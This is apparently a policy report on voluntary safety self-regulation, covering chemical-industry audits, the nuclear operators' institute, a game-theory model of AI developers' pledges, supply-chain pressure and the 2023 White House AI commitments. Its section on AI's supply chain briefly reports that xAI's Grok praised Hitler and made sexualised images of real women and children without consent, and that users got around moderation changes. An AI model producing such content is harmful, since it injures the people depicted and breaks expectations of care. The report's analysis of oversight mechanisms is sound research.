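The accident study reached a similar result to the emissions study. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants owned by 566 companies between 1996 and 2010 and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. Correcting for companies' choice to join the programme did not change the result.

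### Why the audits may have achieved little

An obvious explanation is that the auditors checked management systems instead of results. A company had to show that it set goals, measured its progress and corrected problems, but the certificate did not require any particular level of emissions. A company could therefore pass with modest goals.

However, ISO 14001 also certifies management systems, and some studies have found that it improves companies' conduct. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, analysed about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. Other research is divided on whether it reduces pollution. ISO 14001 may have better results because facilities volunteer for it, and a plant already planning to improve may be more likely to seek a certificate. Responsible Care imposed certification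 on all its members, including those that did not want it.

The way companies paid for audits may also have mattered, because an auditor that often fails its clients risks losing them to a more lenient competitor. Neither study tested this, since that would require comparing auditors the companies chose with auditors someone else assigned.

The programme may already have prevented most of the accidents it could. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found fewer accidents among members between 1988 and 2001, but Li and colleagues, in an earlier draft of their study, found no significant benefit of membership between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that the programme helped mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up. In 1992, the federal workplace safety agency had introduced rules on preventing chemical accidents that also applied to non-members. If most plants had already adopted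 the worthwhile precautions, audits would have prevented few further accidents.

This explanation fits pollution less well, because the programme had never achieved much there. Li and colleagues suggested in 2014 that certification might help where a programme had been failing. They based this on the early draft's favourable finding about emissions, which the published version did not confirm.

The accident study may also have been too small to detect a real benefit. The 2014 draft counted 150 accidents in 16 years, about 55 of them at members' plants. At that rate, members would have about 21 accidents in the six years after certification began. Chance could easily move that number up or down by four or five, so a reduction of a fifth would be hard to recognise. The published study used about half as many observations as the draft.

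Both research teams also had incomplete membership records. Li and colleagues repeatedly asked the association for its 2002 to 2004 membership lists, but it refused. They excluded post-2001 data for companies that were no longer members by 2005. This makes sense for measuring how certification affected plants that stayed, but it hides any departures by laggards that did not want an audit. Such departures would have made the certificate a better guide to a company's conduct without making any plant safer.

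### Programmes that expelled members

An audit matters more when a company loses something by failing or refusing it. Chemical distributors set up their own programme in 1991 and enforced it much more strictly. Nash reports that their trade association suspended several companies for missing a 1992 deadline to submit their self-assessments. All of them later complied and rejoined.

In 1994, the distributors' association began requiring members to submit their environmental policies to an outside testing company, and it expelled three that refused. Four years later, it voted for compulsory inspections by outside auditors, and it expelled nine more companies for refusing them. By April 2000, the auditors had made more than 120 inspections and found only three companies that needed a second one. A company with an inadequate system had a year to correct it and had to pay for the second inspection.

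The association did enforce its rules, but in the cases Nash describes, it expelled companies for refusing an inspection, not for a poor safety record. The audits established only that the required practices were in place. Because the association did not publish the names of the companies it expelled, an expelled distributor would have suffered less public embarrassment than the word "expulsion" suggests.

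Nash compares this programme with three others, as they stood in about 2000.

| Programme | Condition of membership? | Outside checks | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (chemical manufacturers) | Yes | Optional review, led by industry managers | Telling other members who is behind |
| Responsible Distribution Process (chemical distributors) | Yes | Compulsory audits | Expulsion |
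| Sustainable Forestry Initiative (forest and paper companies) | Yes | Optional audits | Expulsion |
| Encouraging Environmental Excellence (textile companies) | No | None | Peer pressure |

A trade association depends on members' fees, so threatening to expel members can cost it money. It can lose members even over rules that the public considers too lenient. The forestry programme had already encountered this problem. BuildingGreen's *AF&PA Loses Members Over Sustainable Forestry* (1996) reported that members were leaving the association while critics were attacking the programme for its lack of independent certification.

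Lenox and Nash studied more than 4,000 US companies in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries to find out whether sanctions affected who joined four industry programmes. In his summary of their 2003 article, Lenox reports that dirtier companies were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner companies were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting dirtier companies had a history of expelling members that broke the rules, and the others did not.

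Responsible Care had dirtier members and expelled none of them. Only the distributors' and forestry programmes used expulsion. This supports the idea that a credible threat of expulsion discourages companies that do not intend to comply.

But four programmes are too few to isolate the effect of one rule, because they covered different industries and gave companies different reasons to join. Distributors, for instance, needed to reassure the chemical manufacturers that supplied them, so losing membership could hurt their business. Lenox himself presents the role of expulsion as speculation.

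A programme can attract cleaner companies without making any company cleaner. Nash noted that researchers still needed to find out whether programmes with stronger monitoring and sanctions improved environmental results. The comparison of the four programmes does not answer that question, because it concerns which companies joined.

Programmes with weak enforcement in other industries have done badly too. *Postcards from the Edge* (Berchicci and King, 2007) reviews studies of a voluntary programme for US ski resorts. Its members had worse environmental records than non-members and showed no sign of having caught up five years after the programme began. In Costa Rica, hotels with an environmental label did no better than hotels without one.

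Government involvement does not guarantee that a programme works. In the 33/50 programme, companies promised the US Environmental Protection Agency that they would cut emissions of 17 chemicals, first by 33% and then by 50%. Berchicci and King cite researchers who expected government oversight to discourage free riding and found that participants improved more than other companies. But Vidovic and colleagues list later studies of the programme that found no such benefit.

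### The nuclear operators' institute

Supporters of industry programmes often point to nuclear power as a success. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to inspect their plants. The nuclear power commentator Devanney stresses that the inspectors were experienced plant operators who knew where to look for problems. They could judge how people ran a plant, whereas many of the chemical industry's reviewers and auditors only confirmed that a procedure existed.

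The operators also had unusually strong reasons to accept inspection. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, they share the cost of compensation for a serious accident at any of their plants. Devanney argues that this made them one another's insurers. He adds that membership in the institute is voluntary only in theory, because a plant outside it would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

The nuclear industry was small and had little competition, which helped. There were only a few dozen operators, and in the institute's early years most sold electricity as regulated monopolies in their own areas, so one operator could explain its mistakes to another without worrying that it would lose customers. Berchicci and King describe research by Joseph Rees, who studied both this institute and Responsible Care. He concluded that self-regulation works better when companies are closely connected, can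 observe one another and have a central place to discuss their rules.

Rees also attributed the institute's success to the government regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a plant to shut down, and the institute could use that threat against an operator that ignored its advice. A chemical company that ignored Responsible Care's codes faced no comparable threat. The commission and the institute still work closely together, and jointly prepared the commission's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), an account of US nuclear safety for an international review.

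Berchicci and King cite a study by Furger in which several organisations monitored shipping companies, and insurers rewarded or penalised the companies according to whether they met the industry's safety standards. This arrangement stopped influencing the companies' behaviour when competition increased and new companies entered the market.

INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says that the typical US nuclear plant produces more than 91% of the electricity it could generate running at full power all the time. Most plants go a year without an automatic emergency shutdown. Workers' total radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents are both about a seventh of what they were in the 1980s.

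These figures come from the institute itself, but others track similar ones. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's trade association, also uses the regulator's ratings of reactors and the number of days plants are shut for refuelling.

It is much harder to say how much of the improvement the institute caused. Every US operator joined, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members as they did for Responsible Care. They can only compare the industry before and after the institute was founded, and many other things changed over those decades. The regulator tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and some companies closed plants that performed badly, which would raise the industry's average.

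Many of the improvements also made money for the operators. A nuclear plant is expensive to build and cheap to run, so each idle day is costly. Better maintenance increases output by reducing unplanned shutdowns. Shorter refuelling stops also increase output, and they can reduce workers' exposure to radiation, much of which happens during these stops. Operators would have had reason to make some of these changes even without inspections, just as chemical companies had more reason to prevent explosions than to cut emissions.

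These measures also do not directly show the risk of a catastrophe. Serious reactor accidents are too rare for anyone to estimate their probability from a few decades of US records. A plant that runs steadily is probably well managed, but it could also be running when a more cautious operator would have shut it down.

The institute is good evidence that competitors will accept demanding inspections when a failure at one harms them all and a regulator can act against those that resist. It is weaker evidence that copying the inspections alone would work. Responsible Care added audits without most of the other conditions, and researchers found no clear benefit.

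### Pledges that competitors can enforce

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses game theory to study when enforceable pledges would work among AI developers. In the model, two companies race to be first to build a dominant AI system, and in each round they develop either safely or unsafely. In the main example, as in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, a company advances one step per round if it develops safely and 1.5 if it develops unsafely. Safe development also costs more. The winner gets a large prize, but a company that has developed unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

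The table gives a company's average gain per round when the risk of disaster is 60%. The figures follow from the payoffs in Han and colleagues' main example, with a prize of 10,000 and a race of about 100 rounds.

| | Rival develops safely | Rival develops unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Company develops safely | 51 | 0.6 |
| Company develops unsafely | 61 | 31 |

A company gains more by developing unsafely, whatever its rival does. It gets 61 instead of 51 if its rival develops safely, and 31 instead of almost nothing if its rival develops unsafely. But if both companies develop unsafely, they get 31 each, when they could have had 51 each by developing safely.

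This conflict exists only at intermediate levels of risk. In the model, two unsafe companies reach the prize 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, so unsafe development is better for both when the risk of disaster is below about 33% (1 − 1/1.5). When the risk is above about 78%, safe development tends to win without any pledge or punishment. Between those levels, companies choose unsafe development even though they would all gain from restraint.

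Han and colleagues then let companies make a pledge before the race. The pledge takes effect only if both companies agree to it. If one breaks it, the other can punish it by slowing it down, but this also slows the punisher. Companies that never pledged face no punishment.

A company can follow one of five strategies:

- pledge, keep the pledge and punish a rival that breaks it;
- pledge and keep the pledge, but leave punishment to others;
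- pledge and then cheat;
- refuse to pledge and develop unsafely;
- refuse to pledge but develop safely anyway.

In the first two strategies, the company develops unsafely if its rival will not pledge.

The researchers simulated a population of 100 companies that met in pairs, tended to copy whichever strategies earned the most, and occasionally tried a different strategy at random. They then calculated how much of the time the population would use each strategy over the long run.

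When the risk of disaster was low, most companies refused to pledge and developed unsafely. When the risk was at the lower end of the range where companies' interests conflicted, they most often pledged, kept the pledge and punished cheats. At higher levels of risk, companies mostly developed safely without a pledge. The pledges therefore increased safety where companies would otherwise have raced, and did not slow them down when the risk was low.

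In the model, punishing every unsafe company, whether or not it had pledged, worked less well. If punishment was effective and punishers lost little by it, it also discouraged unsafe development at low levels of risk, where the researchers considered speed beneficial. If punishers lost a lot, much unsafe development continued at the levels of risk where companies needed restraint. Pledges gave better results in both cases.

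The pledge succeeds partly because a company that refuses it has no safe rival to exploit. Companies willing to pledge develop unsafely when they have no agreement, so refusing leads to a race between two unsafe companies. This is uncomfortable for anyone hoping that careful developers will influence the others, because the careful ones apply pressure by becoming careless themselves. Han and colleagues report similar overall levels of safety in a version of the model where companies willing to pledge stay safe without an agreement, although the mix of strategies changes.

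Punishment must also hurt the cheat much more than it hurts the company that imposes it. In one example, it reduces the cheat's speed from 1.5 steps to 0.5 and the honest company's from 1 to 0.7, so the honest company moves faster. But if punishment slows both by a full step, the honest company stops while the cheat still makes some progress. In the simulations with punishment like this, some companies pledged and cheated.

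The researchers also tried having an outside institution punish companies that broke their pledges, and got similar results. This version is closer to the nuclear industry, where the regulator could act against an operator without any competitor having to give up its own progress.

In the model, a company always discovers when its rival has broken a pledge and can respond in the next round. In practice, outsiders can seldom tell whether an AI developer has broken a pledge, and the chemical industry's audits show that checking that a company has a procedure can fall well short of checking what it does.

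A developer also has no obvious legal way to slow a competitor down. Han and colleagues suggest that companies could enforce their pledges through contracts, or punish a company that breaks its pledge by damaging its public reputation. But Lenox warns that even fines within an industry programme are likely to raise antitrust concerns. He considers whether governments could relax antitrust laws so that companies can punish competitors that fail to comply, though this could also help companies fix prices or keep new competitors out.

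The simulated companies also have many chances to learn, since they meet repeatedly and can copy strategies that worked for others. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, and they may have little chance to learn from a race that ends in disaster. Han and colleagues say their conclusions extend to races with more than two companies, but they leave pledges among larger groups for future work.

The most important difference is who suffers from a disaster. In the model, the company that took the risk loses its own winnings, and nobody else is harmed. The 33% risk level below which unsafe development is better in the model therefore reflects only the companies' gains and losses. If an accident could also injure the public, unsafe development would be worthwhile for society only at lower risks, possibly far lower. A company that refused to pledge could then do serious harm without breaking any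 promise, and this system would not punish it.

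## Safety requirements passed down supply chains

A company that refuses every safety pledge still needs suppliers and customers, and they can set conditions that its competitors cannot. A buyer can ask for proof of safe conduct before placing an order, and a seller can refuse to supply a careless customer. Antitrust law is less of an obstacle for them than for a trade association, because in the United States a company acting alone can generally choose whom to do business with. The company facing the demand then has to decide whether the business is worth the cost of complying and whether the threat to withdraw it is serious.

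### Chemical manufacturers and their distributors

The codes in the Chemical Manufacturers' Association's *Responsible Care* required members to choose the carriers that transported their chemicals with safety in mind, and to review them regularly. Members had to do the same with distributors, which store and resell chemicals. If a member found a distributor or customer handling a product improperly, it had to work with that company to correct the problem. If it saw no improvement, it was supposed to take stronger steps, up to ending the relationship or refusing to sell. Each member judged for itself how much improvement was enough.

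This seems to have been one of the more effective parts of the programme. Nash describes a 1995 study of 16 mid-sized members, which differed widely in how far Responsible Care had changed their own plants. Yet all 16 audited the safety of their carriers, and all said they now required much more of their distributors. Their employees often inspected distributors' sites, and a few companies had stopped using distributors that fell short. These are the companies' own accounts, but they are plausible because inspecting someone else's warehouse costs a manufacturer far less than rebuilding its own plant.

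The distributors' strict programme, with its compulsory audits and expulsions, was largely a response to this pressure. Manufacturers' contracts allowed them to inspect distributors at any time, and a distributor with many suppliers had to go through a different inspection for each. A single audit by an outside firm could replace them all. The distributors designed their own instead of using the manufacturers' review because many of them also bought from companies outside Responsible Care.

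Some manufacturers thought even this audit was too weak. Dow, ExxonMobil and five others negotiated a tougher inspection for distributors that handled especially hazardous chemicals. Its inspectors described how workers actually unloaded trucks, for example, whereas the ordinary audit might confirm only that the distributor had a written procedure. A group of 18 manufacturers paid for these inspections and could read the report before signing or renewing a contract. Because the companies paying the inspectors wanted to know about problems, the inspectors had one less reason to be lenient.

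Nash calls this "lead industry regulation", in which large companies with a reputation to protect set rules for the smaller ones that depend on them. It clearly spread inspections, but it is unknown whether it also prevented accidents, because studies of Responsible Care counted accidents at members' chemical plants and not at their distributors. Nash suggested comparing distributors that handled members' chemicals with those that did not, which would have come closer to an answer.

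### A shared audit scheme

Together for Sustainability (TfS), a group of 58 chemical companies and large buyers of chemicals, now runs a shared version of these checks. A supplier goes through one assessment or audit and can share the result with every member. The ratings company EcoVadis bases its assessments on documents about the supplier's environmental, labour and ethical practices. For an audit, an approved inspector visits the site with 150 standard questions. According to TfS's *Activity Report 2025* (2026), members obtained 16,099 assessments and 605 audits in 2025, or about 27 assessments for every audit.

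Of the 12,289 suppliers that EcoVadis reassessed in 2025, 73% raised their score, and the average gain was about five points out of 100. Wacker, a German chemical company that belongs to the scheme, says that roughly 60% of its own suppliers improved and that it can end its business relationship with suppliers whose results stay poor.

These figures show that suppliers' assessment scores improve, but the suppliers may not have become safer. A company can raise a document-based score by writing a missing policy. TfS also has no comparison group of similar suppliers that faced no pressure from its members. It reports that its suppliers average 55.9 points, compared with 49.5 in EcoVadis's wider pool, but suppliers to large chemical companies may have scored higher from the start.

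Inspectors recorded 5,057 problems in the 452 audits that TfS analysed for 2025, most often in health and safety. Suppliers had documented some progress on 37% of the major and critical problems, up from 24% a year earlier. But auditors had confirmed only 12% as resolved, so for most of these problems buyers have at best the supplier's own account of any progress. Suppliers may have fixed others that nobody went back to check, since TfS members commissioned just 119 follow-up audits.

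### The carmakers' deadline

Chemical companies have also faced requirements from their customers. When Ford and General Motors began to demand ISO 14001 certificates, the chemical association's staff tried to persuade them that Responsible Care was at least as good. Nash reports that Ford insisted on an independent audit. The association's later certification rule included an ISO 14001 option, so pressure from customers may have helped strengthen Responsible Care.

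In 1999, General Motors, Ford and DaimlerChrysler told their direct suppliers to obtain the certificate by 2003. A manager at the industry's joint trade body said that missing the deadline could affect future orders. At Ford, a supplier without a certificate risked losing its "preferred" status. It could still sell to Ford, but would find it harder to win new contracts or keep existing ones.

By July 2003, only 25% of suppliers' plants in North America had the ISO 14001 certificate. *The Adoption of ISO 14001 Within the Supply Chain* (Delmas and Montiel, 2007) examined which suppliers had complied, using data on 3,152 plants of direct suppliers in the United States, Canada and Mexico, 861 of which were certified by June 2003. The table gives some of the study's estimates of how likely each kind of supplier was to be certified.

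| Supplier | Probability of certification |
|---|---|
| Owned by a company six years old or younger | 44% |
| Owned by an older company | 25% |
| Assembles parts made specifically for cars | 30% |
| Makes more general products, such as paint or raw steel | 23% |
| All the characteristics that favoured certification | 66% |
| None of these characteristics | 14% |

Suppliers with specialised equipment depended more on the carmakers because they could not easily sell the same parts to anyone else. New companies had no track record, so a certificate helped them look reliable. Large plants and plants that already held the carmakers' own quality certificate were more likely to comply.

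Certification was also more likely at plants with more public exposure. The odds were about 2.7 times as high at US plants that had to report to the Toxics Release Inventory as at otherwise similar plants that did not. The suppliers that resisted customers' demands were therefore mostly older, smaller and less visible to regulators and campaigners.

Suppliers that sold to the three carmakers were not significantly more likely to have a certificate than other suppliers. *Greening the Supply Chain* (Delmas and Montiel 2009), the published version of the study, describes certain suppliers as more likely to respond to their customers' pressures. But if the carmakers' demand had been the main reason to certify, their own suppliers should have been much more likely to have a certificate.

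The demand may still have had an effect. About 91% of the US plants in the sample sold to at least one of the three companies, so the comparison group was small. On the study's figures, a rough 95% range for the effect of being such a supplier runs from about a third lower odds of certification to nearly half higher. The comparison group was also under some pressure. Toyota gave preference to certified suppliers, Nissan asked its suppliers to set up environmental management systems, and a company hoping to sell to Ford had a reason to prepare.

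Environmental certification rose quickly as the deadline approached, from 4.8% of the US plants in 2000 to 8.5% in 2001, 20.5% in 2002 and 27.4% by June 2003. More suppliers may have followed after the study ended. The carmakers' earlier demand for a quality certificate had been much more successful, and 62% of the plants in the sample held one. The carmakers had punished suppliers over quality certification before, and a faulty part costs a carmaker money, whereas pollution at a supplier's plant usually does not. Delmas and Montiel suspect that suppliers did not believe the carmakers would punish them over environmental certification.

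### Whether a certificate was worth the money

Delmas and Montiel cite estimates that certification cost under $50,000 for a small company and over $200,000 for a large one, excluding any changes the company had to make to pass. A supplier that cared only about money would pay for the certificate if it reduced expected losses by more than it cost. To break even, the certificate would have to lower the chance of losing the profit at stake by an amount equal to the cost divided by that profit.

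The table uses invented profits over the three years a certificate is valid. Certification pays for itself if it reduces the chance of losing the contract by at least the percentage shown.

| Profit from the contract | Certificate costs $50,000 | Certificate costs $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 20% | 80% |
| $1 million | 5% | 20% |
| $5 million | 1% | 4% |

A supplier with $5 million at stake should certify even if it thinks the threat is probably a bluff, while one with $250,000 at stake should certify only if it takes the threat seriously. This fits the finding that smaller suppliers resisted. If the penalty is a loss of preferred status that costs the supplier only a fifth of its profit from the carmaker, every percentage in the table becomes five times as large. Three of the six then reach 100% or more, so certification would not be profitable in those cases even if the penalty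 were certain.

A supplier's risk of being dropped also depends on how many others are certified. Suppose a carmaker has 100 suppliers and can replace no more than five of them without disrupting production. If 75 have no certificate and the carmaker replaces five of these at random, each has about a 7% chance of being dropped. A supplier with $1 million at stake then expects to lose about $67,000, and would not spend $200,000 on certification. If only ten have no certificate, the chance is 50% and the expected loss is $500,000, so certification is worth the price.

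In this example, certification becomes worthwhile once fewer than 25 suppliers are refusing it. Both widespread refusal and widespread compliance can therefore persist, as with racing and restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. With three-quarters of their suppliers uncertified, the carmakers could hardly have punished them all. A buyer in this position might do better to start with a group of suppliers small enough that it could actually drop them.

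### Whether suppliers pass the demand on

A requirement would spread much further if each company that met it imposed it on its own suppliers. Arimura, Darnall and Katayama (2011), in *Is ISO 14001 a gateway to more advanced voluntary action?*, looked for this in a survey of 945 Japanese factories. Of the factories with an ISO 14001 certificate, 66% required their suppliers to take environmental measures, compared with 20% of those without. Certified factories were also more likely to assess their suppliers' environmental performance regularly (54% compared with 31%).

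Factories with environmentally minded managers might assess their suppliers and impose requirements on them even without certification. To allow for this, the researchers used the fact that some local governments helped factories set up environmental management systems without asking them to do anything about their suppliers. They estimated that certification itself raised the probability of assessing suppliers by about 42 percentage points and of imposing requirements by about 51. The first estimate is nearly twice the raw difference, so it depends heavily on the model's correction for hidden differences between factories. *Environmental management system certification and its influence on corporate practices* (González, Sarkis and Adenso-Díaz, 2008) found the same pattern in interviews with managers at 157 Spanish car-industry suppliers.

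Neither study measured whether the next company in the chain did anything differently. The pressure may fade further down the chain. Supply Chain Connect's *The Sustainability Blind Spot Beyond Tier 1* cites an EcoVadis figure that 80% of direct suppliers have no documented process for managing sustainability risks among their own suppliers.

*Cascading Sustainability in Multi-tier Supply Chains* (Wilhelm and Villena, 2021) examines 134 Chinese suppliers of a European electronics company, called "Tronics" in the paper. Large brands often ask their suppliers to pass environmental and labour standards on to their own suppliers, but seldom stop buying from those that don't. Tronics's influence depended partly on its share of a supplier's business. When that share was large, Tronics could persuade even a supplier that broke some of its rules to start checking its own suppliers. It had little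 such influence over suppliers with critical violations, such as a lack of controls on workers' exposure to dangerous chemicals.

### AI's supply chain

A frontier developer needs specialised chips and data centres, which it can build itself or rent from a cloud provider. It can sell its model directly, through an app store, or through a platform that hosts models from several companies. Insurers and government agencies may also do business with it. Any of these companies or agencies could, in principle, ask for the results of tests for dangerous capabilities or for an outside audit of the developer's security. The table shows what each could withhold and why it might hesitate to do so.

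| Business partner | What it can withhold | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Processors | It would give up very large orders |
| Cloud provider | Rented computing power | The developer may own its data centres |
| Hosting platform or app store | A route to customers | The developer has other routes |
| Business customer | Its own spending | It may be unable to judge the evidence |
| Insurer | Cover, or a lower premium | It has few past disasters from which to set a price |
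| Government buyer | Public contracts | It may care more about capability |

Two documented cases, one involving a hosting platform and the other an app store, concern the developer xAI. In July 2025, Microsoft was preparing to offer xAI's Grok 4 model to business customers through its Azure AI Foundry platform. Days before the model came out, the Grok chatbot had praised Hitler on the social network X. Microsoft's staff spent the month "red teaming" Grok 4, or trying to make it misbehave. Dataconomy's *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (2025) quotes a source who called some of the first results "very ugly". Microsoft usually offers OpenAI's new models as soon as they come out, but it planned only a restricted preview of Grok 4.

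In September, Microsoft opened Grok 4 to all its Azure customers. *Sztuczna inteligencja Elona Muska Grok 4 dostępny w Azure AI Foundry*, a Polish news report from CentrumXP, quotes the platform's team as saying it had spent the past month working with xAI on responsible design. The team had run safety tests and compliance checks on the model and turned on Microsoft's own content filter by default.

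Microsoft's checks delayed a frontier model and added a safety filter. But the filter worked only on Microsoft's platform, so it could not affect what Grok produced on X. If the joint work also changed the model itself, those changes could have helped users elsewhere. xAI could keep serving the public while Microsoft's customers waited, which limited the delay's effect on its business.

The Apple case followed a few months later. X users were sharing sexualised images that Grok had made of women and children without their consent, many based on photographs of real people. Three US senators urged Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps. Apple had its own interests to protect. In a letter summarised in *Wyden, Markey and Luján Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, the senators argued that doing nothing would undermine the companies' claims, including in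 court, that their app stores are safer than direct downloads.

Apple found that the X and Grok apps both broke its rules and demanded a plan for better content moderation (The Next Web, *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*). It then decided that X had largely solved its problems but that Grok had not. By its own account, Apple rejected the new version of Grok and warned that it might remove the app (MacTech, *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes*, 2026). After further changes, Apple concluded that Grok's compliance had substantially improved and approved a later version (The Free Press Journal, *Apple Accuses Elon Musk's X App Of 'Still' Making Non-Consensual Deepfakes*, 2026).

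This is the clearer example of a business partner getting a developer to change its product. However, MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) notes that users could easily get around some of the moderation changes xAI made during this period. Public anger and political pressure were also pushing xAI in the same direction, so Apple's threat may not fully explain the changes. The problem was also easy to see, because an app store can look at the images an app produces. It would find it much harder to judge a developer's defences against theft or its tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons.

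Neither case is evidence about whether chip makers, cloud providers, business customers, insurers or government buyers influence developers' safety practices, which remains unproven either way. Private contracts can contain conditions that outsiders never see. Apple made its threat in January 2026, and the public learned of it in April only because NBC News obtained the company's letter to the senators.

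### Developers that can avoid the demand

A business partner can make a developer accept a safety requirement only if complying would cost the developer no more than losing the partner. Suppose a hosting platform brings a developer $50 million a year in profit. If 80% of the platform's customers would buy directly from the developer instead, losing the platform would cost the developer only $10 million a year, and it would refuse a safety requirement that cost more than that.

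A developer that owns its data centres can ignore a cloud provider's conditions, but it still needs to buy chips unless it designs its own, as Google does. A chip maker sells its chips before the developer trains a model on them, so it cannot ask for that model's test results. It could ask about the developer's security or its record with earlier models, and threaten to refuse the next order. If the chip maker depends on a few very large customers, that threat might be no more believable than the carmakers' was.

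A developer that sells directly to consumers has no large business customer that might question its safety practices. App stores can partly fill that role, as Apple did with Grok. But removing the Grok app would still have left Grok available through web browsers and inside the X app, which Apple had already approved.

A developer that reaches the public through several routes can also meet a buyer's safety requirements on one and leave the others unchanged. A content filter on one platform covers only that platform's users, whereas a car supplier's certificate covered a whole plant, whichever customer the parts were for. To change the developer's practices more broadly, a buyer would have to ask about work done before any sale, such as security during training or tests of the underlying model.

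Even that would come too late for a model that the developer has already given away, because anyone with a copy can run it on their own machines and the developer would lose no sales.

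## The 2023 White House commitments: early and late signatories

In 2023, the US government asked AI companies to make safety promises in public. Unlike the carmakers or Apple, it did not threaten to stop doing business with companies that broke their promises. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

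Most of the July signers were leading model developers. Several of the later signers mainly sold software, chips or services, so the commitments extended safety practices to companies with less experience building frontier models.

### What the companies promised

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* contains eight promises:

1. test models for dangerous abilities, using both staff and outside experts (red teaming);
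2. share information about risks with governments and other companies;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and disloyal employees;
4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
5. help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks;
6. publish reports on the abilities, limitations and safety tests of major new models;
7. do research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
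8. use AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change, and support public education about it.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

Some promises were fairly specific, such as requiring testers to pay attention to biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and a model's ability to copy itself. Others, such as "advancing privacy", were very vague. None set a level of danger at which a company would delay or withhold a model. Like Responsible Care's codes, the commitments mostly prescribed activities, so a company could test a model, find a serious problem and still release the model without clearly violating them.

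In July 2023, the promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than the industry's best at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company well behind the leaders could have released new models for years without having to test any of them. In September, the White House changed the clause to cover models more powerful than the signing company's own best, which made the commitments relevant to companies behind the frontier. The new wording still left out models already on the market and any new model weaker than the company's best, however dangerous.

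### How researchers scored the companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on the commitments' wording. One indicator was whether a company limited access to a model's weights to employees who needed them.

A company got one point for an indicator if its own published material showed that it had done enough, and zero otherwise. The researchers used material available by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's main model at that date.

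A zero therefore means the researchers found too little public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish what they had done. The scores could also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

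Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. If they had awarded the same share of points at random, they would have agreed about half the time. The whole team discussed the disagreements and settled on final scores. Small differences between companies therefore mean little, especially on the vaguer commitments.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest (13.3%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The July 2023 signers averaged 69.0% and the September signers 44.6%.

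The table breaks these averages down by commitment, using the scores that Wang and colleagues published for each company. The last column includes Apple.

| Commitment | July 2023 signers | September 2023 signers | All 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying AI-generated audio and images | 100% | 97% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 76% | 61% | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 71% | 41% | 55% |
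| Sharing information | 75% | 38% | 53% |
| Red teaming | 57% | 21% | 35% |
| Helping with society's problems | 43% | 33% | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 71% | 6% | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 38% | 13% | 23% |
| All 30 indicators | 69% | 45% | 53% |

The highest average, for identifying AI-generated audio or images, is misleading because half the companies did not make models that produce such content, and the researchers gave them full marks. The other eight averaged about 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

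The average for protecting weights is also too high, because Palantir got full marks by default as a company that did not develop frontier models. If Palantir had scored zero, as ten other companies did, the average would have been 17%. Among the other companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three points each, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme to detect threats from its own employees.

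### What the gap between the groups shows

Companies that signed later may have scored lower because they were less careful. But the White House organised the signing in rounds, so when a company signed may depend partly on when officials approached it. Lack of time is an unlikely explanation for the September signers' lower scores, because they had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the cut-off.

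Six of the seven July signers belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that works on frontier model safety. They averaged 74.4%, and the lowest-scoring members, Amazon and Meta, each scored 66.7%. None of the other ten companies scored above 53.3%. Inflection, a start-up and the only July signer outside the forum, scored 36.7%, the same as the lowest-scoring September signers. Its score suggests that signing early made little difference by itself, although this is evidence from only one company.

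The forum may have helped its members, since it publishes technical guidance on safety practices. Wang and colleagues also gave companies points for membership, which they counted as evidence of sharing information with others. Leaving out the two indicators this affected most would narrow the gap between the July and September signers only from 24 percentage points to 22. Amazon and Meta did not join the forum until May 2024. Scores from before and after that date might have shown whether joining changed their conduct, but the study scored each company only once.

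Company size probably matters less than whether developing advanced models is central to a company's business. Inflection was small, but IBM, Nvidia and Apple were not. A company that mostly builds products on other developers' models has fewer weights to protect and less reason to set up a large testing programme. Scale AI got no point for internal red teaming because it described no such tests of its own models, although the researchers recognised that it tested other developers' models before release.

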